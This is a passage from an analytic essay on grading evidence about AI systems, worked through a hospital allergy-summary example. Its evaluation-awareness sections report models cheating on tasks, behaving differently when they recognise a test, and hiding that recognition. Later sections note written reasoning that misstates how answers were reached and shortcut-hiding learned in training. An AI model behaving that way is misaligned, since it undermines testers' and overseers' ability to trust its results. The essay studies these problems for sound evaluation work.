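In *Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby imagine engineers who need to show that a test oracle, the tool that judges whether outputs are right, is sound. Their evidence is that they validated it extensively against the previous version of the system. A critic asks whether the requirements have changed since then. If they have, even slightly, the old validation doesn't show how the oracle handles the new ones. Bloomfield and Rushby put the Kemeny–Oppenheim measure at zero and conclude that, without further information, the evidence has no value. Zero seems harsh, since a badly broken oracle would probably have failed the old validation too, but the evidence can't support a claim about the parts that changed.

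AI models can change a great deal between versions. By November 2026, a LessWrong contributor called peralice had reported that models often keep cheating on tasks even when they are obviously being tested, but this finding was out of date within four days. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes an experiment with a task that offers a tempting shortcut. Starting the prompt with a line that said the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work very tentative, but anyone who assumed that the 5.1 result also held for 5.2 would probably have been wrong.

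### Only part of the claim

Many claims combine several properties. According to Bean and colleagues, 61.2% of the benchmarks measured something defined as a composite. "Agentic capabilities", for instance, include working out what a user wants and producing output in the right structure, and a model may be good at one and bad at the other. Bean and colleagues recommend measuring the components separately.

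The allergy claim is also a composite, because a summary can omit an allergy or misstate it. A script that searches each summary for the word "penicillin" will catch most omissions, but it will pass a summary that states the patient has taken penicillin without trouble.

A result may also cover only some of the conditions in the claim. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) reviews earlier studies of whether models behave differently in tests and notes that all of them were in English. Those studies are weak support for a claim about how models behave in Hindi.

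### Models that recognise a test

A test is less relevant if the model recognises that it is being tested and acts differently as a result. Researchers call this recognition "evaluation awareness". There is good evidence that models can recognise tests, but researchers disagree about how much this changes their behaviour.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models to distinguish 413 transcripts of tests from 333 transcripts of real use. It reports each model's AUROC, the chance that the model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. A score of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model in each commercial family did best. All of these models are now out of date, so current ones can probably do better.

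A model that can identify a test when asked may not mention it otherwise. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple et al., 2026) cites a UK AI Security Institute comparison of two Claude models. When the institute asked after each interaction, Opus 4.6 identified tests 45.5% of the time, up from 12.5% for Opus 4.5. But Opus 4.6 mentioned being tested without prompting only 2.3% of the time, down from 11.0%. Researchers who search a model's written reasoning for remarks about tests will therefore miss many cases where the model can recognize one.

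Donnelly and colleagues also tried to detect silent recognition from a model's internal activity. They trained a version of the open model Qwen3.5-27B to add a section sign (§) to its answer whenever it recognised a test, without mentioning the test in its reasoning. None of the three kinds of interpretability tools they used could reliably predict when the sign would appear.

Several studies suggest that recognising a test has little effect on behaviour. Donnelly and colleagues cite work by Knecht and colleagues, who inserted remarks about being tested into the reasoning of open models, or removed them, and saw at most small changes in the answers. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* cites a study of 25 models in which only five had a compliance gap above 1%. (The gap is the difference between how often a model complies with requests when it thinks it is under observation and when it does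 not.)

In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) gave harmful requests to 35 open models, with and without different framings. Only 21 of 140 comparisons showed a significant effect, and a cruder scoring method based on keywords found just one. On average, the models complied with 18.0% of the plain requests, 13.2% when told that a grader would assess the response, and 12.2% when told that the situation was real. If models behaved better in tests, these last two framings should have had opposite effects. It seems more likely that both made the request sound serious, so the study is weaker evidence for test-driven behaviour than its authors suggest.

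The largest differences come from a study OpenAI published on November 3, 2026. Its researchers Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen measured how well six models respected warnings in a safety test and in similar real situations taken from anonymised logs of the company's coding tool, Codex. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). People usually worry about the reverse, that models will behave better in tests than in real use.

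The difference seems to depend on what the model guesses the test is for. When the models correctly guessed that it was about respecting warnings, they succeeded 61.3% of the time. When they guessed that it was about resisting malicious instructions, which would be a reason to ignore a warning, they succeeded 22.8% of the time. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* reports a similar pattern in the open model Qwen3-32B, which was 24 to 46 percentage points more likely to comply when its reasoning treated a request as a test of its ability rather than its safety.

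This may explain part of the disagreement. If recognising a test makes a model more cautious in some cases and less cautious in others, the average effect can be small even if the individual effects are large. But the OpenAI figures don't isolate the effect of recognition. The tests and the real situations match only approximately, so the tests may just have been harder. A model that pays more attention to warnings may also be more likely both to guess the aim and to succeed. peralice's experiment avoids these problems by changing a single line, but it used only one task. The effect probably varies a lot between models and tests, and it can make a model look better or worse than it is.

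Developers could publish more about how evaluation awareness affects their results. Anthropic reported that 43% of the audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2 scored at least 6 out of 10 for evaluation awareness, a level at which the awareness appears to influence a concrete choice. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) complains that the company gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of that influence. Without one, a reader can't tell whether to adjust the audit results up or down. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) mention an outside evaluator that declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model so often remarked that it was being tested.

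The system could have recognised the vendor's synthetic records as a test, since synthetic data is one of the cues that Infobae lists. The vendor could run the same records with and without a line that identifies them as a test, and compare the error rates. But if the rates are the same, the system may have recognised the records both times. A comparison with real records would be more informative.

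### Deliberately difficult tests

Testers often deliberately make a test harder than ordinary use, and it isn't obvious whether this makes the result more or less relevant. For a claim about what a system will never do, a harder test is clearly more relevant. A developer who claims that nobody can trick a model into explaining how to build a weapon will learn little from ordinary conversations, because almost nobody in them tries to trick it.

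The allergy claim is about a rate in ordinary use, so the results of a difficult test are harder to interpret. Suppose that 2% of allergy patients have contradictory records, in which one note lists a penicillin allergy and another denies it, and that the system errs on 5% of these. Those errors alone would amount to 1 per 1,000 summaries, which is already too many. A pilot with 400 ordinary allergy patients would include about eight such records and would have a two in three chance of finding no errors among them. A test on 200 contradictory records would find about ten errors. The difficult test is much more likely to reveal the problem, but the hospital can't convert the 5% error rate into an overall rate without knowing how common such records are.

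Passing a difficult test is good evidence about ordinary use only if the test is difficult in the ways that ordinary use is. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics competition that bans calculators. Its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a model could do well on it and still struggle with larger numbers. Similarly, a system might resolve every contradictory record but miss an allergy in a very long one. Models may also find it easier to recognise difficult tests as tests, because they detect obstacles that look designed to provoke a particular behaviour.

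### Anchors for relevance

Like the scale for correctness, this one is illustrative.

| Level | Anchor for relevance |
|---|---|
| 0 | Another property |
| 1 | A proxy in an artificial setting |
| 2 | The right property, but in an artificial setting or for part of the claim |
| 3 | The right property in a closely similar setting |
| 4 | The whole claim in actual use |

E1 gets a 2. The proof is about the right property, namely whether the summary matches the record, but it applies only to the 70% of allergies in the structured field. (How well a proof describes the running system is a further question.)

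E2 also gets a 2, because it measures the right property on artificial records. If those records keep every allergy in the structured field, E2 has both faults that level 2 describes and still gets a 2. The hospital should therefore write down the reason for each rating as well as the number.

The scale also has no level for proxy evidence that comes from actual use, such as a log of complaints from the wards. The hospital could add an anchor for such evidence or rate it as a 1.

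E3 gets a 4 for relevance because the pharmacists checked real summaries for the hospital's own patients, wherever the allergy appeared in the record, and looked for both omissions and misstatements. This score assumes that the pilot used the current version and included the kinds of wards that will use the system. A pilot on a single surgical ward would get a 3. E3 still isn't strong evidence because the pilot is too small, but the hospital could fix that by running a larger one.

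## Understandability: whether the people deciding can follow and check the evidence

Even if the vendor gives the hospital a correct and relevant result, the medicines committee could misuse it because none of its members understand what it means. Members need to be able to read the evidence, state what it shows and what it leaves open, and check it. They can do this without understanding the system as well as the vendor's engineers do.

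### Reading, stating and checking

Reading a piece of evidence, saying what it shows and checking it are separate abilities. Anyone on the committee can read E2, the vendor's report of no errors in 3,000 summaries, but saying what it shows is harder. A good answer would be that a script found no allergy errors in summaries of invented patients, and that the system might do worse on the hospital's own notes. Nobody on the committee can check E2, because the vendor hasn't shared the records or the script.

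People can also run a check without understanding the result. A committee member could run the proof checker on E1, see it accept the proof, and still not know what the theorem was.

What people can do with evidence depends on their training and their job. Smith, Chopra and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?*, surveyed 250 users of generative AI, 94 people who build it and 56 policymakers. Only 28% of the users thought current transparency practices reflected their needs very well, compared with 53% of the builders and 49% of the policymakers. These figures measure satisfaction, and people who are satisfied with a report may still misread it. Smith and colleagues also cite a study of data scientists who used popular tools for explaining a model's predictions, in which the tools' charts often gave even these specialists a false sense of security.

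### From a bare answer to a machine-checked proof

Bowers and Ludäscher, in *Towards Trustworthy AI Results using Evidence Structures*, want AI systems to supply an "evidence structure" with each answer, which a person or a tool can use to verify the answer without trusting the AI. The right kind of structure depends on the subject and on whether the user is a layperson, an expert or an auditor. Their main example is a conversation with Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, about whether 474,397,531 is prime. The user stays sceptical, and the AI produces increasingly rigorous evidence in four stages.

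At first the AI just answers "Yes", after running a short program that tries every possible divisor up to the square root, about 21,781. A layperson has to take the answer on trust. Bowers and Ludäscher say this stage offers no independently verifiable evidence. That seems a little harsh, since anyone who can program could read the code and rerun it.

Next the AI produces a Pratt certificate. If N is the number in question, the certificate lists the prime factors of N − 1, which here are

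474,397,530 = 2 × 3 × 5 × 251³

and gives a "witness", the number a = 46,305,020. To check the certificate, the sceptic raises a to certain powers and divides each result by N. The power a^(N−1) must leave a remainder of 1, and a^((N−1)/p) must not leave a remainder of 1 when p is 2, 3, 5 or 251.

The same method works for N = 7, where N − 1 = 2 × 3 and 3 can serve as the witness. Dividing 3⁶ = 729 by 7 leaves a remainder of 1, while dividing 3³ = 27 leaves 6 and dividing 3² = 9 leaves 2, so 7 is prime.

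A layperson can check the factors with a pocket calculator by multiplying them together to get 474,397,530. Checking the powers takes dozens of multiplications of nine-digit numbers, and the products can have 18 digits, which is more than most pocket calculators can display. So although Bowers and Ludäscher say the sceptic needs only a pocket calculator, in practice a layperson would need a small program, which someone with no connection to the AI could supply.

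The user then asks why a valid certificate means that N is prime. The AI explains that the powers of the witness leave N − 1 different remainders, none of which shares a factor with N. Only N − 1 nonzero remainders are possible, so these must be all the numbers from 1 to N − 1, and none of them except 1 can divide N. A patient layperson could follow this and perhaps find a gap in it. But Bowers and Ludäscher warn that an explanation in ordinary language may be ambiguous or contain an invented step.

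Finally, the AI writes the certificate and the theory behind it in Lean. The user types one command, and Lean accepts or rejects the proof. A layperson can run the command and can probably recognise the number in the theorem, but would struggle to follow the proof or judge whether Lean is reliable. A theorem about a clinical system would be much harder to recognise.

The evidence therefore becomes more rigorous from start to finish, but a layperson probably understands the most at the third stage, when the AI explains the idea in words. A formal proof also doesn't prevent errors in the report that people read. A summary table in the paper misprints the number as 74,397,531, which is not prime. Its digits add up to 39, so it is divisible by 3, and a reader who remembers the rule from school could check this in seconds.

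A computer can check a larger proof even when no person can read it. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, as 17 million lines of Lean code. Lean's developers declared "full confidence" in it the next day, although Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* points out that no human could digest it. Colleagues soon cut it to 76,000 lines, but Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) says these are still not easy to understand. At the end of the month, Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* reported that the long written accounts of the proof had not yet had a full independent human review.

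### Evidence or presentation?

Understandability may not be a quality of evidence. A proof establishes the same theorem whether its author explains it well or badly, and a good writer can make a confusing test report clear without changing the test. *Explanation as Evaluation*, by Groth, Cochez and colleagues, similarly classes soundness as a logical quality of a good argument, but clarity, accessibility to the target reader and persuasiveness as rhetorical ones. If understandability is not a quality of evidence, the hospital should grade evidence for correctness and relevance only, and send back badly written reports. If it also graded understandability, it might prefer a weak result in plain English to a strong one written in Lean.

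But better writing can't make all evidence checkable. The pharmacists can't reread the vendor's summaries until the vendor releases them, however E2 is worded. Similarly, the AI's short program and the Pratt certificate support the same answer, but a sceptic can use the certificate to confirm it without repeating the search. Finding the factors and the witness took extra work, so the certificate is new evidence rather than a better description of the old evidence.

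Both arguments seem right, but they apply to different abilities. Reading the report depends mostly on how it is presented, while checking it depends mostly on the evidence. Stating what a result shows depends on both, since a clear writer can explain an omission only if the producer recorded it. The hospital could identify problems with the evidence by asking which ones an excellent writer could not fix without getting anything new from the vendor.

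Raters may find it difficult to separate soundness from clarity. Groth and colleagues asked language models to rate a deliberately sound but unclear explanation about a trial of a dementia drug. Google's Gemini gave it 4 out of 5 for soundness by default, but 3 when playing a lay reader, although the argument was the same. This was one anecdotal case with models that are now old, but human raters could easily make the same mistake.

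### Compact proofs

Understanding a system can sometimes shorten a proof about it. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tested this on very small neural networks in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. Mechanistic interpretability means working out which algorithm a trained network has learned. If researchers know the algorithm, they should be able to prove that the network performs well without trying every input.

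Researchers trained 151 networks to read four whole numbers between 0 and 63 and return the largest. There are about 17 million possible inputs, few enough to try them all. This brute-force method gives the exact accuracy, which was 99.92% on average, but takes about 140 trillion arithmetic operations.

The researchers then looked inside the networks and found that each network gives larger numbers more attention, roughly 3.4 times as much for each increase of one, and then copies the number with the most attention. They used this explanation to write shorter proofs. Each proof consists of a program that calculates a figure from the network's internal weights and a mathematical argument that this figure is never higher than the network's true accuracy. The proof's length is roughly the number of operations the program performs.

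One of these proofs relies on the network's simple structure. An input of four different numbers is hard to analyse directly, but the network must get it right if it gets certain simpler inputs right, each with at most three different numbers. The program therefore needs to check only those simpler inputs. Even shorter proofs use more of the explanation and check fewer cases. The table gives averages over the 151 networks.

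| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check only the simpler inputs | 34 million | 95.31% |
| Use the full explanation | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, with cruder estimates | 2 million | 34.9% |

The networks are equally accurate in every row, and only the guarantee changes. It gets weaker because the explanation leaves out small, irregular parts of the network, and the proof has to assume that these parts do as much damage as possible. If two parts do damage on different inputs, a crude proof adds their worst cases together even though they can never happen at once. Gross and colleagues raised the guarantee from 34.9% to 70.2%, mainly by separating the predictable part of one effect from its small variations before assuming the worst.

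These pessimistic assumptions build up. The researchers simplified three of the network's components separately and assumed the worst about how the errors combined. The estimated error was then orders of magnitude larger than the real one, which made the guarantee worthless. Larger networks have many more components, so this build-up is probably the main obstacle to using the method on them.

A compact proof can still be too long for people to follow by hand, as one with 34 million operations is. People read the explanation instead, and the proof tests whether that explanation is good. A short proof based on a misunderstanding of the network would usually give a poor guarantee. Gross and colleagues found that among proofs of similar length, those based on more faithful explanations gave better guarantees.

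In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) used this test to settle a disagreement between two earlier teams, which had given different explanations of small networks that combine permutations (rearrangements of a set of objects). Neither explanation alone led to a useful guarantee of accuracy. Wu and colleagues found structure that both teams had missed, and their combined explanation gave a proof that ran three times faster than trying every input. For permutations of five objects, the proof guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks. For the rest, either the explanation is incomplete or the proof's lower bound on accuracy is too low.

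Later work has extended the method, though not yet to anything like a commercial system. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) gives a formal proof for a part of addition networks that earlier explanations had mostly treated as a black box. Researchers have so far written these proofs by hand for each model and task, but *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) shows how software could in principle construct them, starting from a crosscoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into recurring patterns. The errors are still too large for a useful guarantee about a whole model, so the hospital can't expect a compact proof for its discharge summaries.

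### Readable but false

An explanation can be easy to follow and still be wrong about the system. Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this is often the most readable evidence of how they reached the answer. Bowers and Ludäscher cite several studies that found the written reasoning often doesn't match the process that produced the answer, including Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). Another found that models may deny using information they demonstrably used.

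Attempts to improve a model's written reasoning can make it more misleading. If a developer penalises the model whenever its reasoning mentions a shortcut, the model may learn to stop taking shortcuts, or only to stop mentioning them. The reasoning could look the same in both cases, so a reader couldn't tell from it whether the training had worked.

Suppose the hospital's system adds a statement to each summary that it has checked both the allergy field and the free-text notes. This statement doesn't show that the system checked either one, though the committee would find it reassuring and easy to understand. The pharmacists could add a made-up allergy to the free-text notes of a test record and see whether it appears in the summary. If it doesn't, the system either didn't check the notes or checked them and failed to report the allergy.

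Readable labels for a model's internal activity have a similar weakness, as Ladner and Althoff (2026) found in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*. The labels can change when someone slightly rewords the input. In their example, an auditor sees labels about growing a pathogen and blocks a request. When some words are replaced with synonyms, the labels are about workplace culture instead, and the auditor lets the request through. Part of this instability comes from the models themselves, which also react to small changes in wording.

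Even a check that a layperson can run may not test what it appears to test. Bowers and Ludäscher had an AI map the arguments in a US Supreme Court case and write a program to verify the map. When run, the program prints a tick and a message that the arguments are in a consistent order. But the code never compares their order, so it would print the same message for a map with impossible dates. Bowers and Ludäscher invite readers to inspect the code and decide whether to trust it, but a layperson could not do that.

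All this counts against a proposal by Groth and colleagues to measure an AI system's performance by the quality of its explanations when nobody knows the right answer. A fluent, false explanation is hardest to catch in those cases.

### Studies of readers

In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) tested how explanations affect people's use of evidence. They asked 208 non-experts to judge an AI system's verdicts on eight claims, for example that a windmill can never generate as much energy as it took to build. Half the verdicts were wrong. Participants had up to five minutes per claim to use the verdict or ask for more research, and they could open two source documents with a click. One group saw reasons for the verdict, another saw reasons for the system's uncertainty, and the third saw only the verdict and a certainty score.

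Of the participants who saw no explanations, 83% opened all the documents, compared with 57% of those who saw reasons for the verdict and 55% of those who saw reasons for the uncertainty. Participants found the explanations helpful, but the explanations didn't change their trust in the system or make them significantly better or worse at deciding which verdicts to use. Overall, participants used 73% of the correct verdicts and 36% of the wrong ones.

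Earlier studies that Warren and colleagues cite found that explanations can make people rely too much on AI advice. This experiment's different result may be due to the documents. In studies that put the evidence behind links to other sites, only 10–28% of people clicked them, while nearly everyone in this experiment opened at least one document. The hospital could therefore ask the vendor to include sample summaries in the report, next to the records they came from. The committee should also be wary of impressive figures, because some participants, who didn't know where the documents came from, took the presence of statistics as a sign of a credible source.

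Many evaluation reports leave out information that even a skilled reader would need to check the results. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) examined about 102,000 published results for AI models and found that 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric lacked at least one basic detail needed to repeat the test, such as the prompt or the model's settings. For 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark, only one organisation had reported a result, so readers couldn't compare it with anyone else's.

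Readers may also be unable to tell from a headline score what the tester measured. Reuel and colleagues give the example of a report that GPT-5 scored 0.994 on the MATH benchmark. Their system shows that this figure is the accuracy on one section of one version of the benchmark. It also displays results differently for researchers and policy readers, which should help people state what a score covers.

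Neither the experiment by Warren and colleagues nor the survey by Smith and colleagues tested whether people could say what an assurance case or a test report leaves out. The hospital could easily test this by giving each committee member the report on E3, the pilot with 1 error in 400 summaries, and asking whether the true error rate might be 1 in 100. The right answer is yes, because the upper bound is about 1 in 85. A member who answers that the system errs once in 400 summaries has not understood what the report shows.

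### Anchors for understandability

These illustrative anchors are for one named audience, the hospital's medicines committee, which can call on the hospital's own pharmacists.

| Level | Anchor for understandability |
|---|---|
| 0 | Only the producer can read it |
| 1 | Specialists can read it with special tools |
| 2 | Outside specialists can read it |
| 3 | The decision-maker can state what it shows and omits |
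| 4 | The decision-maker can also check it |

E1 gets a 1 because only a specialist with a proof assistant can read the proof. The vendor could tell the committee in one sentence that the program copies the allergy field exactly, but the committee would have to take the vendor's word that the theorem means this. A 3 would be reasonable if an independent specialist confirmed the summary and explained that it leaves out the 30% of allergies in free-text notes.

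E2 gets a 3. The committee can state what the test covered and that the patients were invented, but it can't check the result. If the vendor released the records and summaries, the pharmacists could reread a sample, which would raise E2 to a 4.

E3 gets a 4, because the hospital has the 400 summaries and the patients' records, and a second pharmacist could reread them. The rating assumes that the committee would pass the test about the error rate. If most members think the pilot has shown that the system errs once in 400 summaries, E3 should get no more than a 2, even if the hospital could easily recheck the count.

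## Proofs about a model and tests of the real system

The hospital's proof (E1) is much more certain than its pilot (E3), but it covers only the 70% of allergies in the structured field. The pilot covers every kind of record, but 400 summaries are too few to settle the claim. Evidence about AI often involves this trade-off, because a proof covers every case within a mathematical description that may not fit the real system, while a test runs the real system on only some of the cases it will meet.

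### Guaranteed Safe AI and its scales

Some researchers think that tests can never give enough confidence in very capable AI, and that developers should have to supply proofs. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a family of methods with three components. The world model is a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect its surroundings. The safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. The verifier produces a guarantee that the system meets the specification within the world model, as either a proof or an upper limit on the probability of failure.

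Each component has its own scale, and the scales have different lengths. A 5 is the top level for a world model but the middle for a verifier.

| Level | World model | Safety specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None, so assumptions stay implicit in the training data | None | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | A black-box simulator learned from data | A pool of human judges | Ad hoc tests |
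| 2 | Machine-learned causal models, checked against human-made ones | Natural language that a black-box AI interprets | Standardised tests |
| 3 | Causal models that human experts have fully audited | Hand-written rules for limited properties | Tests with randomly varied cases |
| 4 | Proven simplifications of the laws of physics | Formal logic with learned components for human concepts | Automated search for failures from outside |
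| 5 | None, because the specification must hold in every possible world | AI-written parts that humans have audited | The same search, using the system's internal states |
| 6 | | Hand-written rules for comprehensive properties | Sampling that would eventually cover every input |
| 7 | | Everything humans might want, in every context | Levels 5 and 6 combined |
| 8 | | | The same, with a known limit on what a finite run leaves uncovered |
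| 9 | | | A proven upper limit on the probability of failure, possibly zero |
| 10 | | | The same, with a proof that humans can read and check |

The verifier scale mostly measures correctness, because each step up gives people more reason to believe that the result holds within the world model. The other two scales mostly measure relevance, because a flawless proof has little bearing on real safety if its world model is poor or its specification is trivial. Dalrymple and colleagues think a strong guarantee needs a verifier at level 8 or above.

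Level 10 adds understandability to level 9 by requiring a proof that humans can read. Dalrymple and colleagues note that a formal proof doesn't really need to be readable, because people can rely on a checking program of a few hundred lines, though the program checks only whether the proof is valid.

The scales rank approaches by how much safety they would provide if they worked, so they don't suit individual pieces of evidence well. E1 scores 9 for its verifier and arguably 5 for its world model, because the program copies the allergy field whatever is happening on the ward. Only its 3 for specification reflects how narrow it is. E3, the most relevant evidence the hospital has, scores 0 for its world model, 1 for specification and 1 for its verifier. But a pilot on real patients doesn't need a world model, because it samples the world directly. The scales are therefore better for comparing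 proofs with each other than with tests.

### When the world model is wrong

Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula for how errors in the world model weaken a guarantee. Suppose that the world model has a probability of at most ε of being wrong at each step, and that someone has proved, within the model, that the system is safe for n steps. The probability that the real system stays safe is then at least

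(1 − ε)^n

If ε is 0.0001, the guaranteed probability is about 0.90 after 1,000 steps and 0.37 after 10,000. The true probability may be higher, because an error in the model need not cause harm. But the formula assumes that the limit on ε applies at each step even after a long run in which the model has been right. If the limit applies only to each step considered separately, the guarantee is 1 − nε, which is 0.90 after 1,000 steps but zero after 10,000.

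Keeping the guarantee above 0.99 for 10,000 steps would require an ε of about 1 in a million. Someone also has to measure ε, usually by comparing the world model's predictions with what actually happens. By the 3/n rule, it would take about 3 million steps without a mismatch to show that ε is below 1 in a million. Much of the testing therefore moves from the AI system to the world model. This may be worthwhile, since developers could reuse one well-tested world model for many systems.

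Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest running a system for a limited time and shutting it down unless it passes verification again. The guarantee is 0.99 for a period of 100 steps, but it falls back to 0.37 over a hundred such periods in a row. The pauses therefore help only if someone uses them to correct the model.

### The case for proof and the objections to it

In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) make the boldest claim for this approach, that it is the only path to guaranteed control of artificial general intelligence. They argue first that tests can miss rare failures and failures that an adversary is looking for. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users found ways round its safeguards within a day of its release. A developer could also hide a backdoor that is cryptographically hard to find without knowing the trigger. Even a million safe miles by a self-driving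 car could become poor evidence if other drivers became more aggressive around it. In *A list of core AI safety problems*, Dalrymple argues that only a statement about every possible situation can rule out failures in untested ones.

The critics mostly accept this premise. It matters less for the hospital, because its claim allows up to 1 error in 1,000 and nobody is searching for the failures. A large enough test could establish such a claim.

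The next premise is that proofs cover every input. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds objects that nobody can prove anything useful about a large model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour. Even a fairly small language model is far too big for current verification tools. Computers also round numbers, so a proof that assumes exact arithmetic is about a different system.

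Replying in the comments on Nora Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, Omohundro accepts that verifying the weights of language models is unlikely to be practical, and proposes verifying their outputs instead. The AI would have to supply a proof with each proposed action, and a simple "gatekeeper" program would check the proof before allowing the action. Ammann, who co-wrote *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, similarly wants guarantees about a world model rather than about the insides of a large AI.

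The gatekeeper resolves the objection about weights, but it makes the AI useful only for tasks where the AI can find a proof. Another commenter asked for an estimate of how much economically valuable work those tasks cover, which seems like the right question.

Andrew Dickson, whose objections Ammann quotes at length, asks how anyone would know that the machine in front of them is the one the proof describes. Ammann proposes cryptographic authentication and tamper-resistant hardware. The hospital could use a much simpler check and compare the digital fingerprint of the installed program with that of the program the vendor verified.

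A third premise is that people can write an adequate world model. Dickson thinks any such model will be severely simplified and uncertain, so the proofs will not be about the world itself. Engineers verified software on the Perseverance Mars lander, for example, but they had no proof that the lander would reach the ground safely, or even that a transistor wouldn't fail. Hatfield-Dodds says adding a world model only moves the problem, because someone must then show that the model matches reality. Hatfield-Dodds thinks developers would do better to spend the time working out directly what could go wrong.

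Ammann replies that a model can be vague as long as it isn't wrong. A model in which the temperature stays below 50 degrees may be accurate without predicting the exact temperature. Such a model is called a sound over-approximation, meaning that it allows for everything that can really happen and perhaps for more. Using one therefore rules out some safe actions. For example, Ammann suggests blocking the synthesis of any virus whose proteins could help it enter a human cell, and admits that this would also block some useful gene therapies.

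Ammann would add a monitor that compares events with the model's predictions and switches to a cautious backup system if the two diverge. Dalrymple and colleagues argue more broadly that every safety method depends on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit.

In a comment on Ammann's post, Hatfield-Dodds calls it "risible" to claim that useful over-approximations are feasible, and says that monitoring would be pointless if there were a guarantee. The second objection seems unfair, because the guarantee holds only if the model is accurate, and the monitor checks whether it is. But that condition makes "guaranteed safe" a misleading name, as one researcher who works on these methods suggests in the same discussion.

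The last premise, that people can write an adequate specification, is probably the weakest. Dalrymple and colleagues admit that "harm" is hard to define. People can measure something that usually goes along with harm, but the measurement may stop tracking harm once a capable system optimises for it. One of their examples is an AI that diagnoses patients. Its specification is to diagnose diseases precisely and recommend effective treatments, and its world model is a model of the human body. Neither is defined in enough detail for a verifier to use.

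Narrowing a specification can make a proof more feasible but leave the question of safety to people, as a dispute about DNA synthesis shows. Hatfield-Dodds understood Tegmark and Omohundro to want machines that prove each DNA sequence is safe for humans, and said this was asking for "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". Omohundro replied that they had not proposed this. In their proposal, a biosafety board would approve a list of sequences, and the machine would provably refuse to make any others. This is far more feasible, but the board still has to decide which sequences are safe, so the proof's relevance to safety depends on the board's judgment.

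Ammann recommends the approach for areas that scientists understand well, such as electrical grids and supply chains, but concedes that formally specifying a chatbot's safety "seems intractable" because natural language is so open. Hatfield-Dodds complains that advocates use closed domains to argue that the approach is feasible and general AI to argue that it is important. That is the best objection in the debate, although verified software for power grids or water supplies would still be valuable. Part of the hospital's system is hard to specify formally, because free-text notes are natural language.

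### Cheap proofs

The effort that proofs require used to be a good reason to doubt they would become common. According to *From Natural Language to Verified Code* (2026), verifying seL4, a small operating-system kernel, took eleven person-years. The verified code for the compiler CompCert is more than three times the size of the compiler.

AI has since made proofs much easier to produce. *Provably Safe AI* (Tegmark, 2025) reported that success rates for automatic verification had risen from 68% to 96% in a year. When AI had to write a program and its proof together, it succeeded 82% of the time in the language Dafny, 44% in Rust and 27% in Lean. By January 2026, according to Lean FRO, the organisation behind Lean, an AI system had solved 8 of the 12 problems in the Putnam mathematics competition while the competition was running.

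Dickson predicted that AI would help with proofs, but that many of the greatest difficulties come earlier, in writing the model and the specification. So far this looks right. A famous conjecture is easier to specify than to prove. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) gives a formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis, which a specialist can check without reading any proof of it, but there is no agreed formal statement of what it means to misstate an allergy.

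### Does the formal statement match the claim?

A proof checker examines only the formal statement it receives, and small changes to that statement can make it false or trivial. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) illustrates this with three Lean versions of a theorem about the maximum of a function. A simpler example shows the same mistakes. Suppose the intended claim is that, in any room with people in it, someone is at least as tall as everyone else. If the translator omits the condition that the room has people in it, the claim is false for an empty room. If the translator swaps the order of "someone" and "everyone", the claim becomes "for each person, someone in the room is at least as tall", which is always true because each person is as tall as themselves. Lean would accept a proof of that claim, but the proof would not show that the room has a tallest person.

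Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, looked for such faults in five popular collections of Lean problems and their variants, about 10,000 problems. Their automatic checks raised 4,833 warnings. For 398 of these, a computer could certify the fault, for example by finding a counterexample. These results show that faulty statements are common even in material that researchers use to measure AI, but the numbers are not error rates, because several of the collections share problems.

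Some faults come from Lean's conventions. For whole numbers that can't be negative, Lean calculates 2 − 3 as 0. Suppose the vendor defines a summary's allergy errors as the number of allergies in the record minus the number in the summary. If the record has two allergies and the summary has three, the error count would be 0, even though the system had invented an allergy. Other statements have contradictory conditions, so anything follows from them. For example, a theorem about records whose allergy field is both empty and full would be valid but would apply to no patient.

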